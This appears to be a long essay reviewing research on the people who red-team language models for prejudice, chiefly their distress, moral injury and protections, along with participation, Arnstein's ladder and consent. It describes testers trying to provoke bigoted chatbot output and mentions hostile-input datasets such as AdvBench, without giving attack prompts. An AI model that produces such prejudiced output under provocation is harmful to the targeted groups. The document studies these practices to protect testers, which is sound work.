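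Many testers treated the chatbot's answers as evidence of what other people privately think. One woman said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from society's data. This gives the chatbot too much authority, since a model's ability to imitate a snob on request is little evidence of how many Koreans agree with the snobbish remarks it produces. But the belief is understandable, because the models did learn from text that people wrote, and it fits the rise in stigma consciousness.

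Participants had particular trouble with answers that cited statistics or sounded logical. Some deliberately ignored their discomfort and rated these answers safe because they wanted to be objective. This harms the test as well as the tester, because developers recruit people from stigmatised groups partly for their ability to recognise prejudice that sounds reasonable, and these testers were learning to distrust that ability.

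Many participants found refusals consoling, even as they regretted failing at the task. Some took a refusal as a sign that the training data also contained people who would defend them, and a few found the chatbot's arguments against prejudice moving. But testing can be distressing even when the model always refuses. One man whose attempts all failed was ashamed because each attempt had required him to use his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior.

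Participants also described benefits, including a better understanding of AI's faults, a sense of competence and a wish to protect others, which Kim and colleagues call empowerment. The evidence for it comes from interviews that the research team held with participants soon after training that had presented red-teaming as a way to make AI safer. None of the questionnaires measured empowerment, and positive emotions did not increase. The participants probably meant what they said, but the benefits are less well established than the distress.

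### Provoking harm and viewing it

AI developers were asking about testers' wellbeing before the Korean study. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62.3% of the people who labelled toxic text said at least once that it affected them more than similar work without such text. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), researchers asked a similar question of people who provoked or labelled harmful language. In two pilots with a total of 120 people, seven said that provoking it affected them less than other work and seven said about the same. The rest thought they had not encountered any harmful language. In one of the later tasks, 13 of 209 people reported a worse effect. These figures may be lower partly because some attacks failed, since testers see little that could upset them when the model refuses. The surveys asked about harmful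 language in general, not about prejudice against the respondent's own group.

At Anthropic, Liane Lovitt interviewed specialists in online abuse, reviewed the literature and surveyed the crowdworkers who took part in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The crowdworkers were positive about the work. Gillespie and colleagues list the protections that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft described around that time, including content warnings, breaks, mood checks and a choice of topics.

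Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming carries a risk that viewing harmful material does not. Unlike content moderators, who review other people's posts for a social media company, red-teamers imitate a malicious person, work out what that person would type, and help to produce the result. This can cause moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

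Most of the evidence Pendse and colleagues offer for this comes from other activities. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Killing is very different from typing an insult, so this shows only that taking part in violence can add to the harm of watching it. A virtual-reality experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave pretend electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, and their bodies showed signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The experiment does not show that the stress lasts.

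*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence from red-teamers. The study surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content for a living, and interviewed 22. It found that people who were good at red-teaming could feel worse about themselves for making a model produce something harmful. One interviewee had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, so the study gives reason to expect moral injury among red-teamers but cannot show how common it is.

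Another interviewee was glad to work from a list of prepared prompts, because they could think "I didn't come up with this." This suggests that giving testers prepared prompts could protect them, though it has a serious drawback if they were recruited for their personal knowledge. Some of the Korean participants felt guilty because they had themselves written views they rejected, or had presented other people's bad experiences as their own.

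Testers who write attacks on their own group, such as a Muslim writing as a bigot, may feel both guilty for writing them and hurt by them. Group members who only judge the output avoid the guilt but can still be hurt, even when software writes the attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that its researchers read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing models' answers, and warns that people who review the output of automated attacks face exposure similar to that of people who write attacks by hand.

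### Who is left with the work

Protections depend on who does the work and whether they can refuse it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed AI models or worked closely with red-teamers. Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said workers had to look after their own mental health. Some interviewees felt they were adding to the harm their colleagues suffered.

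The work often fell to people with little authority. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. An interviewee at an e-commerce company said that men who disliked testing for pornography moved to other work or left, and that managers then gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to resign. By the time of the interview, women did all of it.

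This account comes mainly from one woman, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it cannot show how common the practice is. But it reveals a weakness in letting people opt out. When one person opts out, someone else has to do the work, and that may be whoever is least able to object. Identity-matched testing makes this worse, because few people qualify for each task. If a company has two gay employees and one declines to test for homophobia, the other may feel obliged to accept. An opt-out therefore works only if the organiser is willing to leave a test undone, or to pay someone from outside who wants to do it.

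### Screening

Organisers have little evidence to help them choose among protections. Kim and colleagues used several at once without comparing them. Pendse and colleagues borrow protections used by actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, but do not test them on red-teamers.

Kim and colleagues screened out people with symptoms of hyperarousal because the task might revive a trauma. But prejudice may have caused some of those symptoms, so screening may exclude the people whom prejudice has harmed most. This is a problem whether a developer recruits testers for what they notice or for their standing to judge, because these people have some of the most experience and an especially strong claim to be heard. Screening may also skew the findings, since people who cope well with a stereotype may rate it as less harmful than the rest of their group would.

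It is also unclear how well the screening worked. The questionnaire was designed to detect symptoms of trauma, and the study could not show whether it also predicts who will react badly to red-teaming. A quarter of those who passed still had worrying reactions, and there is no way to know whether the seven people excluded would have fared worse.

Asking people how much a stereotype bothers them may not work either. Two of the 20 participants had chosen the lowest rating, "not uncomfortable at all". One, the man whose attacks all failed, was among the five whose reactions worried the researchers. The other was the woman who felt that the whole world was speaking to her. Two cases are too few to prove much, but organisers should not assume that people who say they are unaffected will stay that way.

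A better approach would be to screen people for particular tasks. Someone with symptoms of trauma might skip the attacks but help to write the harm policy, or describe faults they have already encountered, as disabled people did in Microsoft's workshops. These tasks can also revive bad memories, so the person should be able to refuse them too. A clinician from outside the company could do the screening and tell the organiser only which tasks to avoid. Otherwise applicants would have to disclose their psychiatric symptoms to a company that might employ them.

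### Session limits and stopping without loss

The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect support for time limits. People who spent more hours at a stretch with harmful content tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43), as did those who spent more hours per week (0.36). This does not prove that long sessions caused the poor sleep, and most respondents were not red-teamers. The red-teamers typically spent an hour and a half at a stretch with such content, twice as long as the Korean session.

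The Korean study did not show that 45 minutes is safe, because distress rose within that time. Most participants wanted to continue, but people can be absorbed in a task that is upsetting them. An organiser could keep the 45-minute limit and invite people back another day, after asking how they have felt since the session.

Pendse and colleagues take another idea from research on social workers, which recommends varying each person's cases so that the same kind of suffering does not wear them down. Strict identity-matching does the opposite, since it may give a Black tester only tests for anti-Black racism. Mixing in tests for factual errors or leaked passwords would reduce the exposure without excluding the tester, and would cost less than a counsellor.

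The right to stop offers testers little protection if they lose pay by using it. A crowdworker who is paid for each successful attack, or only for a completed set, has a reason to carry on while upset. Kim and colleagues removed that reason by guaranteeing the full fee. They did not test how the guarantee affected people's behaviour, but it seems unlikely to harm them, and an organiser can afford it more easily than most protections.

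Testers who believe they are protecting their group may feel that stopping would let it down, which adds to any financial pressure to continue. One Korean participant said that the process had hurt her but that such wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical. This pressure is a good reason to have an observer who can end the session. In the Korean study, the observer had training in counselling, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such close attention was feasible mainly because the study was small. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring in a company could become surveillance. Whoever watches a tester for distress should therefore not also assess that tester's work.

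### Debriefing and de-roling

Pendse and colleagues cite actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas, and others who played patients for medical students and began to feel the patients' symptoms. To separate themselves from a character after a performance, actors may debrief by discussing with others how it felt to play the part. They may also de-role, which means deliberately leaving the role by doing something that reminds them who they are without it.

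For red-teamers, they suggest imagining the malicious user as a separate person and using a separate username or chat program for attacks. These de-roling steps take little effort and may help with guilt about having written something cruel. But de-roling is less adequate for people who test models for prejudice against their own group. A disabled tester can stop playing an employer who despises disabled people, but afterwards she is still disabled and may be applying for jobs. She also needs some way to deal with what she read during testing.

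Debriefing may be more useful for that purpose. Kim and colleagues used it to explain that participants' discomfort came from a social problem, not a personal failing. They also recommend teaching testers more about how models work and about the history of the discrimination before they begin. Testers may find a chatbot's insults less convincing if they already understand that a model playing a bigot is not evidence of what the public thinks. The extra teaching is a reasonable response to what participants said in interviews, but it needs a trial. Researchers could give it to a random half of participants and compare changes in stigma consciousness between the two groups.

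### Support from peers and later follow-up

Some participatory projects on distressing subjects provide much longer support. *Cultivating capacities in community-based researchers in low-resource settings* (Palfreyman, Riyaz and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of violence and young people's mental health in Sri Lanka. Its 21 peer researchers, aged 18 to 29, interviewed people they knew in three rounds between March and October 2021. They had chosen the topics themselves. Before they started, they role-played difficult situations, such as a relative interrupting an interview. One still felt unprepared after two days, so the core team added more practice.

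After each round, every peer researcher debriefed with a "buddy" from the core team who spoke the same language. The team chose the word "buddy" so that the debriefing would not feel like a meeting with a supervisor. Peer researchers also kept private diaries and could withdraw without penalty. All 21 finished, though some described in structured journals their shock, frustration and disgust at what they had learned about their communities. The team analysed these journals only after the work had ended, so that people would feel free to criticise it. Many praised the support, and none described the emotional work as unreasonably hard.

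This evidence is encouraging but limited. No other group did the same work without the support, and the peer researchers, nearly all of whom had been to university, were also co-authors of the paper. Listening to a friend describe violence also differs from provoking abuse from a model. Red-teaming organisers could most easily copy the continuity of the work, which gave the Sri Lankan team several chances to notice a problem and change how it worked. When a tester logs on only once, the organiser has just one chance to notice a problem.

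None of the peer researchers asked for outside help, which Palfreyman and colleagues think may reflect the support they already had. At DEF CON, nobody used the therapists on call, and organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may not seek help because of stigma, or because they don't recognise that they need it. Some content moderators feared that a company counsellor would report them to their employer, and others did not want to upset the counsellor with what they had seen. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support, compared with 72% of all respondents. Organisers therefore have to ask people whether they are well, preferably in a way that keeps their answers from the company.

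Pendse and colleagues report a study of content moderators in which those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers made mental health services available. Using the services was not associated with lower distress, but this does not show that counselling fails, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. The study suggests that organisers should give testers a chance to talk to one another, which crowdworkers seldom have. Confidentiality rules can discourage these conversations. Pendse and colleagues think that a non-disclosure agreement may cover a model's faults without covering a tester's feelings, but few testers would risk assuming so. The agreement should state that testers may talk about how the work affected them.

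Distress can appear after a session has ended, so an organiser could contact testers after a week and again after a month, and offer to pay for counselling for anyone who needed it. These check-ins would also supply the evidence that the Korean study lacks. But they require a list of names, which can expose people in a stigmatised group. An independent organisation could hold the list, send the follow-up questions and delete the names afterwards.

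### Counting safe answers as successes

In the Korean study, only a harmful answer counted as a success, so participants felt they had failed when the chatbot treated their group decently. Kim and colleagues propose recording good answers as achievements too. They have not tested the idea, but it addresses a conflict that participants described clearly. Participants identified 139 instances of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' answers and only 41 of safe behaviour, and some complained that the safe answers all sounded alike. Examples of good answers could also show a developer how to reply to prejudice with more than a stock refusal.

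If every safe answer earned a point, testers could score by asking easy questions, and the developer would learn nothing about the model's faults. It would be better to credit a serious attempt and a well-explained judgement, whatever the chatbot replied. The man who was ashamed after his attacks failed would then have had a useful result to show for them, but he would still have had to describe himself as inferior to get it. Changing the score cannot remove that harm, which strengthens the case in STAR for asking members of the targeted group to judge answers rather than provoke them.

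## Who chooses the questions and interprets the results

Breaks, counselling and fairer scoring make testing less harmful, but they give testers no say over what the developer tests or what it does with the answers. Researchers still use the ladder of participation, which Sherry Arnstein devised for American city planning in the 1960s, to tell whether a decision is shared or only appears to be.

### Arnstein's ladder

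*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked eight kinds of it by how far citizens could determine the outcome. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods.

On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people's support or to correct their supposed failings. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because citizens may hear and speak, but only officials decide. Under placation, for example, a few citizens sit on a board where officials can outvote them. Citizens begin to hold power at partnership, where both sides negotiate the rules and neither can change them alone. Under delegated power, citizens have most of the votes or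 a veto, and under citizen control they run the programme.

Arnstein's example of therapy came from Pennsylvania, where a hospital doctor sent a seriously ill baby home with instructions to feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to childcare classes. Counselling for testers would be therapy in this sense if a company offered it instead of fixing the model. Arnstein did not object to psychological help itself and thought civil rights workers who faced violence in the South needed it.

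A crowdworker who receives a fixed harm policy is on the informing rung of Arnstein's ladder, since the developer explains the rules and the worker cannot change them. Being paid does not move the worker up. Arnstein pointed out that officials could employ poor people at any rung, and that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them. When the instructions are open-ended, as in Anthropic's exercise, the arrangement is closer to consultation, because the developer learns what the worker considers harmful but does not have to act on it.

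An expert whom the developer asks about the harm policy is on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. If she sits on a standing panel whose advice the developer may reject, she is on the placation rung. Her influence also depends on whether she knows what else the developer could do. Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children. The mothers did not know that free health insurance was possible, and they asked for something small because they thought they might get it. An expert who sees only a draft list of harms may likewise suggest another harm when she would rather have questioned the product's purpose.

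A community organisation that can change or stop the test is in a partnership if both sides must agree, and has delegated power if it makes the final decision. In Philadelphia, residents protested that the city had written its Model Cities application without them. They drafted their own section on participation, and the city adopted it word for word. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. It could also delay any plan until the two sides had settled their differences.

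Even so, the city council could veto the result. An organisation that can stop a red-team test has similarly limited power, because the developer may release the model anyway, knowing less about its faults. It has power over the product only if the developer has agreed not to release the model until the test is complete and both sides have settled what to change.

Developers are unlikely to offer testers this power unprompted. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power significantly with residents, and in all but one of those, the residents had forced the city to negotiate. They could do this because they lived near one another, could threaten to oppose the city's grant, and could send delegations to Washington. Testers who work alone online and never meet would find it much harder to force developers to negotiate.

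Arnstein warned that the ladder was a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. A project can also sit on several rungs at once, for example if it lets testers define harm but excludes them from the analysis. Placing each decision on the ladder is therefore more useful than giving the whole project one rung.

### When researchers hire peers

Peer researchers might have more influence than testers, since they join the research team and often stay for months. Ross and colleagues (2023), in *I will play this tokenistic game, I just want something useful*, interviewed 34 people in Toronto who had worked as peer researchers in the previous ten years. Each job had required experience of at least one of four communities: transgender and non-binary people, racialised people (those whom others treat as belonging to a non-white race), users or survivors of mental health services,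 and people who use drugs. An academic and a peer researcher conducted each interview. One academic and one peer member of staff then separately coded all the transcripts and discussed their differences.

Many participants said research teams had hired them for an identity and then looked down on it. One thought the lead researcher had wanted to show off an openly trans woman as the leader of a project in which she had almost no role. At one site, peer researchers had to fight for the electronic keys that let them into the building. Some found that their colleagues did not want their help interpreting the results. A participant who had worked as a mental health researcher said colleagues wanted a "perspective" and did not expect comments on the quality of the analysis.

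Teams could also value one part of a person's experience and disparage the rest. One participant said that researchers invited him because he had HIV, then discovered that he used drugs or had been in prison and treated this as a "negative value". Identity-matched testing carries a similar risk because it sorts people by one or two characteristics. For example, a developer that recruits someone to judge homophobia may not want to hear that person's views on poverty.

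Participants often knew they were tokens and accepted it. One agreed to be "the trans expert" in the hope of getting something useful for the community, and others stayed because they thought the research would be worse without them. When the promised benefits never came, people who had put up with disrespect for the sake of their community felt betrayed, which Ross and colleagues count as a separate harm. Some participants made formal complaints. Others, including an Indigenous woman who had considered a human rights complaint about racism at work, decided that complaining would be exhausting and change nothing.

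The interviews cannot show how common such treatment is. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the recruitment flyers. The paper also deliberately focuses on harms, although some participants described benefits too. But the participants came from four communities and had worked on many different projects, so a single bad employer cannot explain what they reported.

*Community-based participatory research in a heavily researched inner city neighbourhood* (Damon, Callon and colleagues, 2017) found more enthusiasm and much of the same disappointment. The study took place in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, a poor neighbourhood with Canada's largest street drug scene, where studies are so common that some residents rely on them for extra income. The researchers planned the project with the Vancouver Area Network of Drug Users (VANDU), an organisation run by drug users, who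 elect its board. Three board members chose a peer researcher, who worked on the design, the interviews and the analysis. Between July 2010 and February 2011, the team interviewed 14 people who had been both peer researchers, on six local projects, and research subjects.

The interviewees consistently supported participatory research in principle, and described the difference between it and ordinary research as "night and day". They said peers asked questions outsiders missed and got franker answers. Several said the work had made them more confident, made their drug use safer or helped them get a job later. Yet most had also worked on projects that were participatory only in name. One man felt he was there as "a tick on the score sheet". On another project, peers took people through a questionnaire while a researcher sat at a desk and paid the respondents.

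For these interviewees, being involved meant that researchers learned from them and sometimes changed their minds. One knew a researcher had listened when the researcher admitted never having thought of something. A developer could apply the same standard to red-teaming. If testers often object to the harm policy but it never changes in response, their involvement is probably for show.

Ross and colleagues disagreed about the remedy. Some favoured a bill of rights for peer researchers, internal evaluations and training for research teams. Others wanted to move away from hiring peers and look for different ways to share power. Their own project had the problem it was studying, because the grant and the peer researchers' contracts ended before the analysis was finished.

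Damon and colleagues recommend training and support that do not depend on any one project, and a grievance process outside the research team. The community would lead in setting it up and decide whom it should represent, and universities would probably have to pay. They offer VANDU as a model, but accept that no organisation could fully represent everyone who uses drugs.

An independent grievance process would help people who don't complain to a supervisor because they expect nothing to come of it. Their silence is as weak a sign of safety as the unused therapists at DEF CON. But neither team tested such a process, and it would achieve little without enforcement. Researchers in the Downtown Eastside usually want to come back, so local organisations could refuse to work with anyone who ignored a ruling. A developer that recruits online can find other testers, so it would have to agree in advance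 to accept the ruling.

### Participation-washing

Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation presents superficial or exploitative involvement as participation, often to make a decision it has already taken look legitimate. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work means that people supply or label data, often without consent or pay. In consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides, and the paper places participatory action research in this category. Most red-teaming is participation as work, with some consultation.

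They also warn, drawing on architecture and planning, that once cities require a participation workshop before they approve a building project, the workshop can become a performance whose results the experts ignore. Something similar could happen if regulators required AI companies to consult affected groups before releasing a model.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives two older examples. In the 1920s British officials in Africa governed through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look like participation. In the 1970s and 1980s large American companies involved office workers in designing the technology they would use. This improved the products, but the companies did not have to give the workers any benefit or power in return. The second example is closer to red-teaming, because a developer can want honest criticism and act on it while keeping every decision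 for itself. Six of the seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism also comes from inside the industry.

These arguments include examples but do not measure how often participation goes wrong. A review of 80 papers on participatory AI gives some indication. It found that most projects involved people only as consultants, according to *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers used a framework based partly on Arnstein's ladder, according to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024).

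Red-teaming may leave even less room for influence. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts that developers use to test models. The people who build a dataset decide which harms it covers, and anyone who reuses it inherits those decisions. In AdvBench, for example, a widely used set of 500 hostile inputs, harm means a breach of the model's own safety constraints. People who have faced a stereotype have a say in that definition only if the developer consulted them when setting the constraints. Drawing on earlier research, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that affected communities are often absent from safety evaluation or included only as tokens.

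But even limited consultation can expose mistakes that experts have missed, as one of Arnstein's own cases shows. Planners in Denver believed that shopkeepers in a poor neighbourhood were overcharging residents, who therefore "badly needed consumer education". The residents replied that the shops, although expensive, gave credit and advice and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners could have ignored them, but they dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead.

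A low rung on the ladder therefore means that people have little power, though their advice may still be useful. A consultation can find real faults and still mislead the public about who made the decisions. Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations if organisers design them for the particular setting, ask the right people and document the process. A developer could make its consultation easier to check by announcing beforehand which decisions were still open, then publishing what it changed and which advice it rejected.

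### Two alternatives from 2026

In two recent projects, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators asked people to describe what a good image of their community or culture would show, rather than to attack a model. Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with three non-profit organisations. One represented people with visual impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation signed a contract, received financial support and agreed to publish the resulting images openly. A project lead from each spent three days a week on the work.

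The leads first chose about ten photographs that represented their community well and explained each choice. They arranged their main themes as a magazine, consulted members, and then built a library of about 400 images with written descriptions. Finally, they rated about 300 AI-generated images from one to five.

The project leads chose the themes, the vocabulary and the rules for photographs. One library therefore refers to "people of short stature" and another to "people with dwarfism". The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments excluded pictures that showed strangers, while the American lead avoided the problem of children's consent by asking adults to donate pictures from their own childhoods. She also said that she would feel validated if some images still showed people staring at someone with dwarfism, because this was true to life. A developer trying to remove prejudice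 without consulting anyone might well have filtered those images out.

Microsoft's researchers kept control of the framework. They chose the two kinds of disability because internal tests had shown that image generators depicted them especially badly. They found the organisations through company contacts. To make the data suit machine learning, they designed the library around five themes with four sub-themes each, although they let the American organisation use three themes. They also chose the image generators and removed clearly offensive results before the leads saw the rest.

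This filtering spared the leads much of the exposure that distressed the Korean testers. Thieme and colleagues note that asking marginalised people to red-team can become exploitative, and they want people to have a choice about when they engage with negative material. But Microsoft made much of that choice for the leads, who could not judge whether the removed images were offensive. The filtering also missed a few pictures that made adults with dwarfism look like small children. An organiser could instead describe the removed images and let people decide whether to see them.

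The second project was much shorter. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held one-hour online workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain and 17 people from the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Kerala. Participants discussed images of objects from their own culture, such as a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat. They said which images could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good image must show.

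The researchers wanted a rubric for each object, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a language model could apply to any number of images. Participants supplied the ideas, but the researchers, some of whom belonged to the communities, wrote the rubrics. The researchers also chose the objects, reduced each discussion to between five and ten criteria, and left out points that participants strongly disagreed on, such as whether a guide cane could have red tape on it.

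Participants needed only an hour to find faults. When the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a rubric by itself, the rubric required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. Real notetakers have either a standard keyboard or a braille one, so an image of either could be accurate, but blind participants preferred the braille version, which suited their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

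The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the rubrics. It judged 50 images of each object and agreed with a researcher on 78% to 88% of them. High agreement was easy to reach because the researcher rejected most of the images. Only 8% of the braille notetaker images passed, so rejecting every one would have produced 92% agreement, compared with GPT-4o's 82%. For five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did.

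Looking at accepted and rejected images separately is more informative. GPT-4o accepted only 22% of the Tamil board game images that the researcher had accepted, and it accepted 17% of the racing boat images, all of which the researcher had rejected. It was accurate about the colour of a cane (98%) but not about the arrangement of braille dots (39%), and many of the criteria it applied badly were highly important to participants. A community could therefore define what makes a good image and still have little effect on the score.

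| Decision | Thieme and colleagues | Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the images should cover | Project leads chose the themes | Researchers chose six objects |
| What makes an image good | Project leads, after consulting members | Participants proposed criteria and researchers selected them |
| What to do about disagreement | Project leads negotiated or decided | Researchers left out contested criteria |
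| Format of the data | Microsoft, with some flexibility | Researchers |
| Who judged new images | Project leads, after Microsoft's filtering | A researcher and GPT-4o |
| Whether to change an image generator | The companies that made it | The companies that made it |

The workshops ranked as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. The disability project came close to partnership on the content of the libraries, but the organisations had no power over the image generators. Thieme and colleagues leave open how best to use the libraries to improve a model.

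The closer partnership also took far more of people's time. Johnson and colleagues argue that short workshops limit the burden on participants, and that companies with general-purpose models would have to deal with thousands of communities. They suggest showing community members a rubric drafted by a model, and arranging a longer discussion only if the rubric differs greatly from the members' own understanding. This would save time, but people who start from a draft may correct its details without questioning its terms, much as the mothers in Arnstein's surveys asked for playgrounds.

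Both projects show how people could help write the standard that judges apply, without first having to provoke insults from a model. Neither can replace red-teaming, because neither looked for the worst a model could produce.

### Who may speak for a group

A developer that wants to share decisions must choose whom to share them with. Workshop participants disagreed with one another about 33% of the images. Johnson and colleagues accept that leaving out contested criteria may favour the dominant view within a group.

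An organisation can sometimes deal with disagreement better than researchers who collect separate opinions. The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments held a workshop for 16 of them, all younger adults living in Nairobi. Some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The project lead thought that imposing this view could deny rural people their own identity, and proposed to consult them. On later visits to the countryside, he unexpectedly met blind farmers and added farming to the library, a correction that averaging the 16 opinions from Nairobi would not have produced.

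But organisations also decide whose opinions reach the developer. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature consulted 57 people, but no elderly members. The American organisation has more than 7,500 members, but its lead consulted only board members and committee chairs, five at one meeting and 18 at another. Its themes changed least after consultation, although three cases cannot show that the narrow consultation was the reason. Its members are mainly families, including many relatives of average height, so even a vote of all members would not have isolated the views of people with dwarfism.

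Thieme and colleagues respond that no method includes everyone perfectly, and that communities should decide who represents them. This is a good reason for developers not to choose the spokespeople, but leaders who depend on a developer for money or status may still serve it more than their members, as chiefs could under colonial rule. Arnstein found that the residents who took part in Model Cities came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their approval of a plan was weak evidence of what unemployed, young or very poor residents wanted. She thought partnership worked best when leaders were accountable to an organised community and had the money to hire and dismiss their own advisers.

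Developers have practical reasons to go through organisations anyway. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved some form of participation and found that most recruitment went through organisations. The team also interviewed five AI researchers, who all relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers was less reliable, and one interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. Another interviewee warned that researchers who stay within their own networks keep talking to people with the same interests. The team did not interview community groups, so the study lacks their explanation of why the emails went unanswered.

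Some projects use an intermediary to find participants and manage the imbalance of power between them and the developer. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, call these intermediaries participation brokers. A good broker may make it easier for participants to object, but one who works for the developer is another gatekeeper.

Recruiting individuals directly can reach people who belong to no organisation, or who disagree with the one that claims to represent them. Johnson and colleagues treated their participants as experts on their own experience, without asking them to represent everyone who shared their identity. Developers should treat individual testers the same way. If 20 Muslims rate a model's answers as harmless, the developer has learned what those 20 people think, and advertising the result as Muslims' approval would be participation-washing.

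The developer should therefore choose between recruiting individuals and working through an organisation according to why it wants people's help. To find faults, it needs individuals with varied experience, including some whom no organisation knows. To decide the harm policy, it needs people with a claim to speak for others, so an elected organisation such as VANDU is a better partner than a few hand-picked testers. The organisation should also consult people outside its membership. Whether it can consent on their behalf is a separate question.

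Whichever route it takes, the developer should record who was missing, as Thieme and colleagues did for each organisation, and where people disagreed. A harm policy could then mark a joke about blind people as disputed, so judges would know that some blind people found it acceptable and others did not.

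## Consent by individuals and by communities

Each tester has to consent individually, and an organisation that helps to write a harm policy does not gain the right to volunteer its members for testing. It is less clear whether the community should also have a say, given that the results may describe all its members even though only a few took part.

### What valid consent requires

Research ethics in the United States usually starts from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission completed in 1979. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. People need to know what they are agreeing to, understand it and be free to refuse.

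Consent can lack information, understanding or voluntariness even when the other two are present. A tester may receive an accurate contract in language she can't follow. A prisoner may understand a study perfectly and still join because refusing seems unwise. The Belmont Report presents this as a dilemma, since excluding prisoners to protect them also takes away a choice. Employees who red-team their own company's model face a milder version of the same pressure if the manager who asks for volunteers also decides on promotions. Money and loyalty can also put pressure on people.

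Loyalty is a particular problem in participatory research because an invitation from an acquaintance can be hard to refuse. For *Peer Research in Action III*, Flicker, Roche and Guta (2010) interviewed 16 peer researchers in Toronto and held two focus groups with people who ran such projects. Many participants thought that community members were more inclined to join a study when someone they knew invited them, so Flicker and colleagues suggest that someone at arm's length should go through the consent procedure. If a developer recruits through a gay men's charity, the charity could pass on the invitation, and an outsider could explain the risks and obtain consent without telling the charity who declined.

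Flicker and colleagues also observe that ethics boards often see research as a short relationship, in which a person signs a form, fills in a survey and leaves. That view fits PAR poorly, because the group may change its question with each cycle of research. Someone who agreed to discuss a clinic's opening hours has not agreed to discuss her HIV status, even if the group later decides that stigma is the real problem. PAR researchers therefore treat consent as a process, and ask again when the question, the risk or the use of the data changes.

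Researchers can ask for consent again without using another form. *Community Harm Risk Assessment Review Board and a Reflective Praxis Guide* (McGee, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports examples of harm that researchers, evaluators and others gave at two conferences, and these included rigid, bureaucratic consent procedures. People who face a new form every week will probably stop reading it, so a short conversation when something important has changed is likely to work better.

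### The Havasupai blood samples

The dispute between Arizona State University and the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, shows how individual consent can be too narrow. The fullest official account is the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and at that stage American judges read disputed facts in favour of the people suing.

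In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but he did not rule it out. Almost immediately she applied for and received a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe. Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. In return, the university let 15 members attend some summer courses free. By November 1991 Markow had reported that members' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation for the diabetes.

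Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere went on using the samples for at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, on subjects that included schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of ancient peoples from Asia to North America. The Havasupai, however, believe they originated in the Grand Canyon. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's defence of one of these dissertations and asked how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission. The student gave an equivocal answer. In May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

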